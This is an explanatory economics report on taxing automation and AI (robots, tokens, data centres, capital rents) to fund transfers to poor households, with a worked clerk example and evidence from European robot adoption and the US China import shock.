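# Taxing automation to pay transfers and rebates to poor households that lose labour income

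## What does it mean to compensate poor households for automation?

An automation tax with rebates is a proposal to share the gains when machines or artificial intelligence (AI) take over work that people used to do for pay. The government would tax each extra unit of automation, at a rate low enough that firms still automate, and pay the revenue out to households. Everyone might get the same amount, or poor households that have lost pay might get more. Economists have modelled versions of the scheme, but no country has implemented it.

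An invented clerk lives alone and earns $30,000 a year entering invoices. She has $1,000 in the bank and owns no shares. Her country has 100 one-person households and produces $10 million a year. Twenty of its people are clerks like her, seventy-five do other jobs, and five own the firms. The firms then buy software that reads most of the invoices. Each clerk works fewer hours at a lower rate, and annual pay drops to $24,000. Output rises to $10.3 million, and people in other jobs earn the same as before. The five owners therefore receive all $300,000 of the new output plus the $120,000 that used to be the clerks' pay, so together they are $420,000 a year better off.

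The clerk's pay is labour income, as distinct from income from assets or the government. She is an exposed worker, meaning that machines or AI can do many of her paid tasks. If the owners gain more than a normal return on what they spent on the software, economists call the extra gain "automation rents".

The example exaggerates how few people own the firms, though not wildly. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures for late 2025 in which the top 1% of US households by wealth held 50.2% of company shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half held 1.1%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone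 has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Capital can become more concentrated than labour because people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children, whereas each person has only their own labour to sell.

### What automation does to pay

Automation does not necessarily lower the clerk's pay. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that source of pay, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, and the resulting higher output raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. From industry data, they conclude that displacement sped up over three decades while reinstatement weakened, and that this helps to explain slower employment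 growth.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites one estimate that adding one robot per thousand US workers lowered wages by 0.42%, but another that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15% on average, and by more for less experienced workers. The second estimate doesn't measure pay, so it shows only that there was room to raise wages.

How automation affects workers depends a lot on how firms design the tool. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an uncertified beginner through a repair step by step, so the airline no longer needs a trained mechanic for it. The other suggests tests and fills in paperwork for a trained mechanic, which makes the mechanic's training worth more. They sort technologies into five kinds: those that make labour more productive, make capital more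 productive, automate tasks, level out expertise, or create new tasks. They argue that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, some workers gain from AI and others lose. Workers whom AI can replace move into the tasks it has not taken, and their wages fall even while output rises, because they compete with AI that keeps getting cheaper. Wages rise in line with output for doctors, teachers and others who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it, and rise even more for the engineers who build it. So the winners who could compensate displaced workers may include well-paid workers as well as shareholders.

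For the clerk, a loss of pay quickly becomes a loss of consumption. Bayraktar's model tracks each household with a simple budget:

change in wealth = return on wealth + pay + government payments − consumption

Someone with $200,000 invested at 5% receives $10,000 a year whatever happens at work, while the clerk's $1,000 earns $50 a year. Her pay has dropped by $500 a month, so her savings cover the gap for two months. After that she has to spend less, because her wealth cannot fall below a floor.

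The same thing happens in the more optimistic of Bayraktar's two main scenarios, in which automation brings large productivity gains. Total consumption rises by 18%, but among low-skilled households with little wealth, labour income falls by 26% and consumption by 17%. Bayraktar chose the scenario's parameters rather than estimating them, so the result shows that it is possible for a country to get much richer while its poorest workers consume less.

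The marginal propensity to consume is how much of one extra dollar a household spends, and it depends on whether the dollar is income or wealth. The estimates here are for wealth. In one of the tax experiments in Bayraktar's model, the low-skilled households with the least wealth spend about 28 cents of an extra dollar, compared with 14 cents for the richest high-skilled households. Federal Reserve estimates are much lower, at 7.5 cents for the bottom four fifths of the income distribution and 0.8 cents for the top fifth. The levels aren't directly comparable because the model's unit of time is not a calendar year. But in both sets of estimates, poorer households spend more of the extra dollar, which is one reason to send money to them first.

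### Winners could pay losers

In the clerk's country, the owners gain $420,000 and the clerks lose $120,000, so the owners could compensate the clerks in full and still be $300,000 ahead. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks turned this kind of calculation into a test for economic reforms. Under their test, a reform is desirable if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer.

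The test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Such compensation is a theoretical possibility, "not a fact", according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, and Kaldor thought it a political question whether the landlords should get any money. A change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and is much harder to achieve. Pareto had already rejected hypothetical compensation in 1894, when he wanted compensation to count in policy only if somebody carried it out (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999). By that standard, the software has only harmed the clerk so far, because nobody has paid the compensation.

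Hicks was also uneasy that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he wrote that progress had accumulated "a roll of victims" as a result. He still refused to say that losers should always be paid, and in a footnote he considered the hard-boiled reply that people ought to have allowed for such risks. He wrote that this reply is probably decisive for inventions.

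This is awkward for anyone who cites Hicks in favour of compensating the victims of automation. His reply fits an investor, who can spread money over many firms, better than it fits the clerk, because almost all her wealth was her ability to do one kind of work and she had no obvious way to insure it.

The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass. Counting everything in dollars of a single output, as in the clerk's country, hides this problem.

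A government that intends to compensate replaced workers must still decide what full compensation is. Jackson and Kanik consider two targets. One keeps replaced workers at their old level of consumption, which is $30,000 for the clerk. The other gives them an equal share of the gains, which raises the clerk's consumption to $30,900 because output has risen by 3%. Under equal sharing, the tax rate on the winning workers has to keep rising as AI improves. If the government only holds replaced workers' consumption steady, the rate rises at first but later falls, because a richer economy can cover a fixed sum more easily.

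### From the tax to the household

The scheme tries to turn "could" into "do", in four steps.

1. Firms pay an automation tax, such as a levy on robots, AI usage or automated tasks.
2. The government collects revenue, which is the tax rate times the amount that firms still automate, and loses some of it to the cost of collection.
3. A payment rule divides what is left. Under a universal rebate every person gets the same sum. A targeted transfer is larger for people with low income, low wealth or losses from automation, or goes only to them.
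4. The household receives the money and spends or saves it.

Whatever the government charges the tax on is the tax base, and a tax base shrinks when the tax discourages it. Bayraktar writes the middle two steps as a formula:

payment = (1 − share lost) × tax rate × amount of automation × weight

The weight represents the payment rule. It averages one across all households, so a universal rebate gives every household a weight of one, while a targeted transfer gives some households more than one and others less. Bayraktar assumes that 15% of revenue is lost before it is paid out, so the pass-through (the share that remains from one stage to the next) from revenue to payments is 85%.

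Suppose the clerk's government introduces such a tax. Firms automate somewhat less, and output reaches $10.26 million instead of $10.3 million. Each clerk now earns $25,000 instead of $24,000. The tax raises $80,000 and costs $12,000 to collect, which leaves $68,000 to pay out.

| | No automation | Automation, no tax | Tax, equal payment | Tax, payment to clerks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National output | $10,000,000 | $10,300,000 | $10,260,000 | $10,260,000 |
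| Clerk's pay | $30,000 | $24,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Payment to clerk | $0 | $0 | $680 | $3,400 |
| Clerk's total income | $30,000 | $24,000 | $25,680 | $28,400 |

The scheme gives the clerk cash and also keeps her pay $1,000 higher than it would otherwise have been, because firms automate less. The replacement share is the fraction of her lost labour income that the cash payment replaces. She still loses $5,000 of pay with the tax in place, so the equal payment replaces about 14% of her loss and the targeted payment 68%. Even with the targeted payment, she is $1,600 worse off than when she began, while the owners are $280,000 better off after tax. The owners could cover the remaining loss for all twenty clerks with another $32,000.

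Either channel can work without the other. A tax high enough to stop firms from automating protects pay completely but raises no revenue. A proportional tax on profits can fund cash payments without affecting pay, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out, because a firm that prefers $100 of profit to $90 still prefers it when the government takes a fifth of either. A positive-revenue tax, meaning an automation tax low enough that firms still automate, uses both channels, but the more it deters automation, the less automation remains to tax. The pay channel also reduces output. In the example, the country loses $40,000 of production to raise the clerks' total pay by $20,000, and a critic would ask why the owners should not just give the clerks the $20,000.

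Payments can also change wages, so economists prefer to study compensation in general equilibrium, where wages, prices, saving and investment all adjust to a policy. Hicks had warned that almost any form of compensation would affect production. The Yale economist Aleh Tsyvinski and Nicolas Werquin calculated how such effects change compensation through the income tax (described in Tsyvinski's *How can we reform tax systems to take into account automation?*). They started from an estimate that one more robot per thousand US workers cut wages by slightly under 2% near the bottom of the wage distribution and raised them by 0.5% near the top.

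Cutting taxes for people who lose income to automation changes how much they work, which changes their wages again, so the government has to account for these further changes when it sets the compensation. The lowest-paid tenth need a tax cut worth 110% of the income they lost. The best-paid tenth pay extra tax worth 125% of their gain, and the package roughly balances the budget. This is encouraging for the idea that the losers can be compensated, but the calculation concerns small changes and adjusts the income tax without taxing robots.

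Bayraktar compares steady states, the long-run positions that a model economy reaches once it has fully adjusted. Individual households still gain and lose skills and savings in a steady state, but the overall distribution does not change. The comparison leaves out the transition, which may last for the rest of a 55-year-old clerk's working life.

Nobody has tried the full scheme, so the evidence on it is partial or indirect. Models like Bayraktar's contain all four steps, but their results depend on assumptions about technology and ownership. Existing tax and benefit systems show which payments reach poor workers and which miss them. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments with universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, have generally found only small reductions in work, and that no country has adopted it permanently. Those experiments test the payment without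 the tax needed to fund it.

Governments have also returned money from other taxes to households, as some do with carbon taxes. These programmes show fairly well how cash gets from a tax to a family, but they are a poor guide to how taxing automation would affect a clerk's wages. The evidence on wages comes mostly from models and from studies of how earlier machines affected pay.

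## How much labour income do poor households lose, and how much do existing benefits replace?

Factories have used industrial robots for decades, so robots provide one of the longest records of what happens to pay when machines take over tasks. Robots mostly replace routine work, which follows the same steps each time, and tend to help people whose work varies. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared US local labour markets whose industries adopted robots at different speeds. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and also lowered wages. The areas that got the most robots after 1990 had followed similar trends to other areas before then, so an older local decline probably doesn't explain the loss.

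Studies of Germany and Japan, by contrast, found that robots left total employment unchanged or even raised it. But total employment can stay the same while some people lose work and others gain it, so it is a poor measure of how low-paid workers fared.

### What robots did to pay in 14 European countries

Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023), in *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*, studied how factory robots affected household incomes in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and nine Central and Eastern European countries between 2006 and 2018. The number of robots in use in these countries grew by more than 80% over that period. They left out Southern Europe because of its severe recession in those years.

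A simple count of robots would overstate automation in a growing industry, because a factory that doubles its output may buy twice as many robots without changing which tasks people do. Doorley and colleagues therefore subtracted the growth in robots that output growth alone would explain:

adjusted robot growth = increase in robots per worker − (output growth × robots per worker in 2006)

Suppose an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers in 2006 and added 8 more per thousand by 2018, while its output grew by 20%. Two of the 8 new robots only matched the growth in output, so the measure is 6 per thousand workers.

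Doorley and colleagues next divided each country's workers into 30 groups by gender, education and age. A group counted as more exposed if it earned more of its pay in industries that adopted robots and held more of the routine jobs there. Firms may also buy robots because wages or demand are already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. To isolate the adoption that came from better technology, the researchers used robot adoption in the same industries in five countries outside the sample.

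Compared with less exposed groups, a group whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap) ended up with hourly wages about 4% lower and an employment rate about 2 percentage points lower. The wage result held up under many checks, but the employment result is statistically weaker. Average real hourly pay in the sample rose by roughly 30% over the period, so for many people the 4% loss meant a smaller rise. In Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Hungary and Poland, robots reduced wages by more than 5% for the lowest-paid groups, about twice the reduction for the highest-paid.

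### How European benefits absorbed the shock

To get from wages to household incomes, Doorley and colleagues used EUROMOD, a computer model of the tax and benefit rules of every EU country. The model applies those rules to surveyed households and calculates each one's disposable income, which is its income after taxes and benefits.

They ran the model on 2018 households, and again on a version of 2018 in which robots had stayed at their 2006 level. For the second run, they removed the estimated effect of robots from each worker's wage. They also gave people with jobs more weight in the sample, and people without jobs less, until employment matched what it would have been without the extra robots. The difference between the two runs is the effect of robots on household incomes.

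Robots had very little effect on income inequality. The change in the Gini coefficient of disposable income ranged from −1.2% in Czechia to +1.5% in Slovakia, and was smaller than 1% in most countries. These are percentages of the coefficient, so a 1.5% rise would take a Gini of 0.300 to 0.3045. Doorley and colleagues assumed that robots did not directly affect firms with fewer than ten workers, but dropping that assumption raised the largest effects only to about 2%.

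Germany shows where the shock went.

| German income measure or policy | Effect on the Gini, as a share of its 2018 value |
|---|---|
| Robots: individual income before taxes and benefits | +2.5% |
| Robots: household income before taxes and benefits | +3.7% |
| Taxes | −0.2% |
| Benefits | −3.9% |
| Robots: household disposable income | −0.1% |

Benefits did nearly all the cushioning and taxes very little, though their effects don't add up exactly to the final figure because each is calculated separately. In Czechia and Slovakia, benefits reduced the Gini by even more, 6.0% and 4.0%, but in most of Eastern Europe they reduced it by less than in the West.

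In the detailed results from Doorley and colleagues, pooling income within households made the shock slightly worse in most countries, most visibly in Western Europe, although their abstract credits pooling with absorbing part of the shock. They attribute the worse outcome to who lives with whom. If a machine operator lives with a nurse, the nurse's steady pay can cover the operator's loss, but if two machine operators live together, both wages are at risk. Pooling doesn't affect the clerk, because she lives alone.

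A change in the Gini doesn't measure how much of a person's loss a benefit would replace. The closest figures that Doorley and colleagues cite come from a simulation in which every household's income before taxes and benefits falls by 5%. Taxes and benefits offset around 60% of that loss in Belgium, Germany and Denmark, but only 20% to 30% in some Eastern and Southern European countries. At those rates, a household that loses €1,000 would end up about €400 worse off in Germany and €700 to €800 worse off in those Eastern and Southern European countries.

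Romania, one of the EU's poorer members, offers weak protection. Its 2018 tax and benefit rules would have cushioned the robot shock noticeably less than its 2006 rules. Pulkka and Simanainen (2021), in *Socio-Economic Performance of European Welfare States in Technology-Induced Employment Scenarios*, simulated a much harsher shock, in which technology put large numbers of people permanently out of work in Romania, the rest of the EU and the UK. They moved workers into unemployment according to the estimated automation risk of their occupations, gave them the incomes and benefits of similar unemployed people, and then ran the EUROMOD tax-benefit model.

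Romania ranked worst of the 28 countries for both poverty and inequality. Government revenue there fell sharply while social spending rose only a little, so people who lost their pay received little to replace it. Finland and Luxembourg did best on poverty. The exercise is a stress test rather than a forecast, and it assumes that governments would not change any policy in response to mass unemployment.

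### What US benefits replaced after the import shock

Some of the clearest US evidence on lost pay and government payments comes from imports. Chinese exports of furniture, textiles and electronics surged from the 1990s, and US factories that made the same goods shrank. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have studied the effects for more than a decade. In follow-up work described in Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, they presume that losing a job is equally damaging whether imports or technology caused it. That is plausible for the person who lost the job, but less so for the local economy, because import competition hit particular factory towns very hard, while software can reduce office work in many places at once.

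Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage and salary income fell by $549 per working-age adult, or about 2.1%, relative to less exposed areas. As a check, they separately estimated how much income fell because of lost jobs ($331 per adult) and because of lower pay among people who still had jobs ($156). The total, $487, is close to the first figure.

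In the same household data, income from Social Security (the federal pension and disability system) and welfare rose by $17 per working-age adult, or about 3 cents for each dollar of lost pay.

Counting every kind of government payment gives a higher number. Total transfers rose by $58 per resident, or $113 per worker. About 70% of working-age adults had jobs, so the lost pay comes to roughly $790 per worker, and transfers replaced about 14 cents of each lost dollar. This conversion is rough, since the pay and transfer figures come from different datasets. Government payments rose as follows for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker:

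| Government payment | Extra dollars per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 |
| Social Security retirement | 10.00 |
| Social Security disability | 8.40 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | 7.20 |
| Education and training | 3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | 3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 |
| Everything else | 6.50 |
| Total | 57.73 |

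Some of these estimates, including the largest, are imprecise, but the overall pattern is unfavourable for the clerk. Almost a third of the money is medical care, which is valuable but can't be used to pay rent. Another third is retirement and disability benefits, which mostly support people who have stopped working. The pattern lasted, and by 2019 Social Security and Medicare made up nearly four fifths of the extra transfers in exposed areas, while aid for people on low incomes had barely responded.

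Trade Adjustment Assistance shows that a programme can target the right people and still give them almost nothing. Congress created it for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, and it grew faster in percentage terms than any other programme in the table. But it started from about $2 per resident, so the increase was only 23 cents. Brookings reports that the programme's overall effect on income per person in exposed areas was "vanishingly small".

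The clerk's pay fell by $6,000. At the US rate of 14 cents per dollar, she would get back $840, part of it as health care. At the German rate of 60 cents, she would recover $3,600. The real gap is probably smaller, because the European figure includes the tax that people no longer owe on lost pay, while the US figure includes only transfers. The European figure is also a simulation of what the rules provide, whereas the US figure measures what governments paid in each area.

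Both figures are averages, and the clerk may do worse than either because she still has a job, with fewer hours at a lower rate, and many benefits begin only when a job ends. In the US estimates, pay cuts among people who kept working made up almost a third of the lost labour income. Unemployment insurance replaces little of that loss. Wage insurance, which tops up the income of people whose pay has fallen, is meant to cover it.

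### How small effects on inequality can hide large losses

The Gini coefficient can fall when a worker gets poorer, so the European results do not establish that robots do little harm. Suppose a country has two people, a pensioner with an income of €15,000 and a worker with €25,000. Its Gini is 0.125. If a robot reduces the worker's pay to €20,000, the Gini falls to 0.071, even though the worker has lost a fifth of her income and the pensioner has gained nothing.

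In simulations by Doorley and colleagues, lower wages reduced the Gini by 1% to 2% in Czechia, Belgium and Germany because they brought workers' incomes closer to those of pensioners and people without jobs. Job losses raised the Gini by 1.2% to 1.5% in Belgium, Slovakia and Hungary. In many countries the two effects on the Gini largely cancelled out, but workers whose wages fell and workers who lost their jobs were both worse off.

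The method also spreads each loss evenly across a group. An average wage loss of 4% could mean that everyone lost 4%, or that one person in five lost 20% and the rest lost nothing. Doorley and colleagues found that robots narrowed the spread of wages within groups, so they argue that their inequality estimates are upper bounds. This is a fair argument about wages, but it is less reassuring about people who lost their jobs, because they have no wage to include in the spread.

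The simulations leave out any extra income that owners of capital earned from robots, because household surveys capture top incomes badly. In the clerk's country, that would mean leaving out the owners' entire gain of $420,000. So the European study is good evidence that benefits can protect low- and middle-income households from a moderate shock, but it cannot show how the gains from automation were shared.

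An area's total employment can also be a misleading measure of recovery. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), which follows places and people separately, reports that by 2013 US areas hit by imports had gained enough jobs of all kinds to replace the factory jobs they had lost. Employment then grew faster there than in less exposed areas. But population grew faster still, so the share of people in work stayed lower, and about two thirds of the net job growth between 2000 and 2019 was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

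The new jobs also went mostly to other people, including young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs. Few of the original factory workers moved into other industries, and they became less likely to leave the area. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Places versus People* that these workers never fully recovered their lost earnings.

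Employment fell sharply among factory workers who began in the bottom third of the US wage distribution. Those in the middle third also lost jobs and became more likely to drop into the bottom third. Employment fell slightly among the best-paid third, who had essentially caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019. If a government had tied compensation to the number of local jobs, it would have stopped paying in 2013, while the poorest of the original workers were still behind.

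Poorer countries can have the same problem. Brazil opened its economy to imports in the 1990s, and employment in the exposed regions stayed lower for years. The effect was larger than in the United States.

### AI and low-paid work

Robots and imports mainly hit factory workers, but AI can do many office tasks, and exposure is often highest in well-paid jobs such as programming, finance and law. Poor households are directly exposed where low-paid work consists of reading, typing or answering questions, as in invoice processing, data entry and call centres. Cleaners, cooks and care workers have few paid tasks that AI can do today, so it affects them mostly through its effects on other people.

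Indirect effects can be large. In the 2013 import study, Autor and colleagues found no significant fall in average manufacturing pay, but pay in the rest of the local economy fell by about 0.76% for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker. Their explanation is that people who lost factory jobs spent less in local shops and restaurants, and some looked for work there, which pushed wages down. The manufacturing average may also be misleading, because laying off the least productive workers first would keep it up.

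If AI removed well-paid office jobs in a city, café staff there could lose pay in the same way, even if AI did none of their work. A payment limited to people whose own tasks AI had taken over would miss them. They could also gain if the people who profit from AI spend more nearby, but the effects of imports can't be used to estimate the size of that gain.

For directly exposed workers, the effect on pay depends on how much extra work there is to do. The AI assistant that raised productivity by 15% was used by customer-support agents. If each agent handles 15% more queries and the total number of queries stays the same, the firm needs about 13% fewer agents. If cheaper support leads customers to ask more questions, or the firm to offer more support, the firm may keep all its agents.

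Older forecasts are a poor guide to which jobs are at risk. Pulkka and Simanainen used risk scores based on the assumption that machines cannot do tasks that need social or cognitive intelligence. The scores are highest for jobs that require no specific skills or training. Language models now write, analyse and hold conversations, so the scores understate the risk to better-paid office workers. This affects Pulkka and Simanainen's ranking of countries less, because the ranking also depends on how generous benefits are.

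Language models have been in wide use for only about four years, while the European robot study covers 12 years and the longest US import studies cover nearly 20. In the US data, the gap between places that recovered and people who did not became clear only in the second decade. Early data on AI and employment can therefore show which jobs are disappearing, but not yet whether low-paid workers who lose income to AI will get it back.

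## What would be taxed, and how much could it raise?

In the clerk's country, an automation tax raised $80,000, but the example did not specify what the government taxed. It could tax robots, AI usage, computer chips, income from capital, or automation rents. Some of these are hard to define, others can move abroad, and some are small compared with the losses the revenue should cover. The same arithmetic limits how much a government can raise from any of them.

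### Why a higher rate can raise less money

How much a tax can raise depends on how fast its base shrinks as the rate rises. Suppose that without a tax, software in the clerk's country reads 100,000 invoices a year. The government then charges firms a fixed sum for each invoice that software reads, and every extra dollar of tax leads firms to hand 20,000 invoices back to people. Nobody has measured this response for a real automation tax, so the 20,000 is an assumption that fits the earlier example.

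| Tax per invoice | Invoices that software reads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100,000 | $0 |
| $1 | 80,000 | $80,000 |
| $2.50 | 50,000 | $125,000 |
| $4 | 20,000 | $80,000 |
| $5 | 0 | $0 |

Revenue peaks at a tax of $2.50, when firms automate half as much as they would without the tax. At $5, firms stop automating and the tax raises nothing. Taxes of $1 and $4 raise the same amount, but the $4 tax cuts automation by four fifths.

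The general formula for a base that shrinks in a straight line is:

revenue = t × B × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the tax rate, B is the base without a tax (100,000 invoices) and T is the rate that ends automation ($5). The slope of this curve, B × (1 − 2t/T), is zero when t is half of T, so revenue peaks at B × T/4, or $125,000. Real bases may not shrink in a straight line, but for any base, revenue peaks where a 1% rise in the rate shrinks the base by 1%.

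A government that wants to compensate the clerks can set the tax well below the rate that raises the most money. In the earlier example, the $1 tax slowed automation enough to restore $1,000 of each clerk's lost $6,000. If pay recovers in proportion to the tax, a $1.50 tax would leave each of the twenty clerks $4,500 short, or $90,000 in total. The tax would raise $105,000, or $89,250 after the 15% that the government loses in collection. That would cover almost all of the clerks' remaining loss if only they received it. If all 100 people shared it equally, each clerk would get about $890.

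The tax would probably raise more at first than it could sustain. A firm that has just signed a software contract can do little to avoid a new charge this year, but over ten years it can redesign the work or send it abroad.

### Robots

A robot tax would charge firms for each robot they use or buy. This would make each extra robot more expensive, which would affect firms' decisions to automate. But robots are hard to define. A welding arm clearly counts, but many ordinary machines also save labour, such as a packing line with no part that anyone would call a robot. Firms could avoid the tax by switching to equipment just outside the definition, or by buying finished parts made by robots abroad. For this reason, Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, doubt that robot taxes have a place in a well-designed tax system in the near future.

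A robot tax would also not apply in the clerk's case, because the software that reads invoices is not a physical machine. Taxing automated tasks directly, as in the invoice example, would cover her case, but the tax office would have to know which tasks people used to do. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists two cruder substitutes that employers would pay, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. An employer could avoid both by automating as people retire or by growing without hiring.

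South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2017, when it announced a cut of up to two percentage points in the tax credit for investment in automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though the government was reducing a subsidy. A tax and a subsidy cut both make machines more expensive, so they have a similar effect on a firm deciding whether to buy one. A smaller credit leaves more money in the general budget, but households that lost pay to automation had no special claim to it.

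### AI tokens

Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so a token tax avoids much of the difficulty of defining a robot. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on model usage at the point of sale. This would make each use of AI slightly more expensive, which in principle discourages automation.

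A fixed charge per token would soon become too high as token prices fell. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $10, but a 2,000% tax after one 200-fold fall cuts the price to 5 cents. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price avoids this problem.

The main token bill in the US Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would charge companies a percentage. Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 6 August, and it went to two House committees. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Those rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise with unemployment. Casar said in an interview excerpted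 on TaxProf Blog that using both measures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

A company that sells $100 worth of tokens for $100 would owe $2 on the token measure and $3 on the revenue measure, so it would pay $3. The token measure sets the tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue, perhaps because it gives many of them away.

At these rates a token tax would hardly affect whether a firm automates, because it falls on what the firm pays for AI, which can be a tiny fraction of what the firm saves by using it. Suppose the AI that reads the clerk's invoices costs 12 cents for each one. A 3% tax would add about a third of a cent per invoice and raise $360 a year from 100,000 invoices, while the country's clerks have lost $120,000 in pay. The $1 charge in the table would be a tax of more than 800% on the same AI.

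For every $100 billion of AI sales, Casar's 3% tax would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each US resident. If AI displaced a tenth of US workers, roughly 16 million people, and each needed $6,000 a year, the transfers would cost $96 billion. The gap would narrow because AI sales would presumably be much larger by then, and the tax rate would be higher if unemployment had risen. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, counts it as an advantage that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job loss turn out wrong.

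That is only partly true, because the number of tokens used doesn't show whether AI is replacing a worker or helping one. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that AI does both, and that the balance will keep changing. In the earlier aircraft example, the tool that replaces a trained mechanic and the tool that helps him might use the same number of tokens. If use of the helpful kind grew quickly, the tax would raise a lot of money when few displaced workers needed it.

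Firms can also avoid buying tokens by running open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Casar's bill would tax firms that do this if they use the models to cut workforce costs. The tax office would then have to establish why a firm's payroll fell, which is the same problem that arises in taxing automated tasks.

### Chips and data centres

Computing hardware is harder to hide than software. A government could tax AI chips when firms buy them, or tax the data centres that house them. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging data centres with more than a megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Shared equally among all US residents, that would be about $5 each per year.

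This tax would be cheap to collect because meters already record electricity use. But it is a blunt way to influence the choice to automate, because it raises the cost of all computing. A data centre that trains an invoice-reading model pays the same rate as one that streams films. Operators can reduce their tax by using more efficient chips, which may be welcome, or by building in another country. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, raises the concern about building abroad in response to separate Senate proposals to end tax breaks for US data centres, which would not affect foreign ones.

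A government could instead sell permits. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others in which countries cap the total number of robots and the amount of computing power that companies may build. Companies bid for permits and can trade them afterwards, and each state pays out the proceeds as an equal "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies pay before they build, evasion is harder than with a tax on later profits. As with the invoice tax, revenue is limited, because permits are almost worthless if the cap is loose and there are few to sell if it is very tight.

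### Capital income and automation rents

A tax on capital income falls on profits, dividends, interest and gains from selling assets. Its base is far larger than AI sales and includes income from farms and shops as well as from automation. Whether it discourages automation depends on when firms may deduct the cost of their machines.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $105 a year later, and the tax rate on profit is 20%. If the firm can deduct the whole cost at once, it saves $20 of tax, so the machine costs it $80. A year later it pays $21 of tax on the $105 and keeps $84. It has earned 5% on its $80, the same return as without the tax. If it has to wait a year to deduct the cost, it pays $100 up front, owes $1 of tax on a $5 profit, and keeps $104. Its return falls to 4%, so a firm that needs 4.5% won't buy the machine.

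Immediate deduction also changes who pays. With a 20% tax, deducting a $100 machine reduces the government's revenue by $20 now. If the machine earns a normal return of 5%, the government collects $21 next year, which is the $20 plus interest. If the machine brings in $130 instead, the government collects $26. The extra $5 is 20% of the $25 by which the machine beat a normal return. A profit tax with immediate deduction is therefore a tax on rents, meaning returns above normal, and a firm that would have bought the machine without the tax will still buy it.

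Bill Gates revived his idea of a robot tax in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports his objection that employers pay payroll tax on workers' earnings but can usually write off a robot at once. But employers also deduct wages at once, so with the write-off, the profit tax treats the robot and the worker equally. Payroll tax is what favours the robot. Ending the write-off would offset that advantage and work much like an automation tax. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full deductions for equipment investment and adding excise taxes on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation.

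The rents can be hard to find. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the leading AI developers, were not profitable as of October 2026 and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are very profitable, but he cites figures that put their effective federal rates between 1.4% and 7.9% for 2025, when the official rate was 21%. Part of that gap is only delayed tax, because a firm that deducts the cost of a data centre today cannot deduct it again later.

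Companies also move rents to places with lower taxes. For example, a company can pay a subsidiary in a low-tax country to use an AI model that the subsidiary owns, so that the profit appears abroad. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, recommend stopping firms from shifting intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Owners of small firms can more simply take their own pay as profit when profit is taxed at a lower rate. But Bastani and Waldenström note that cooperation between tax authorities has made it harder to hide capital income offshore.

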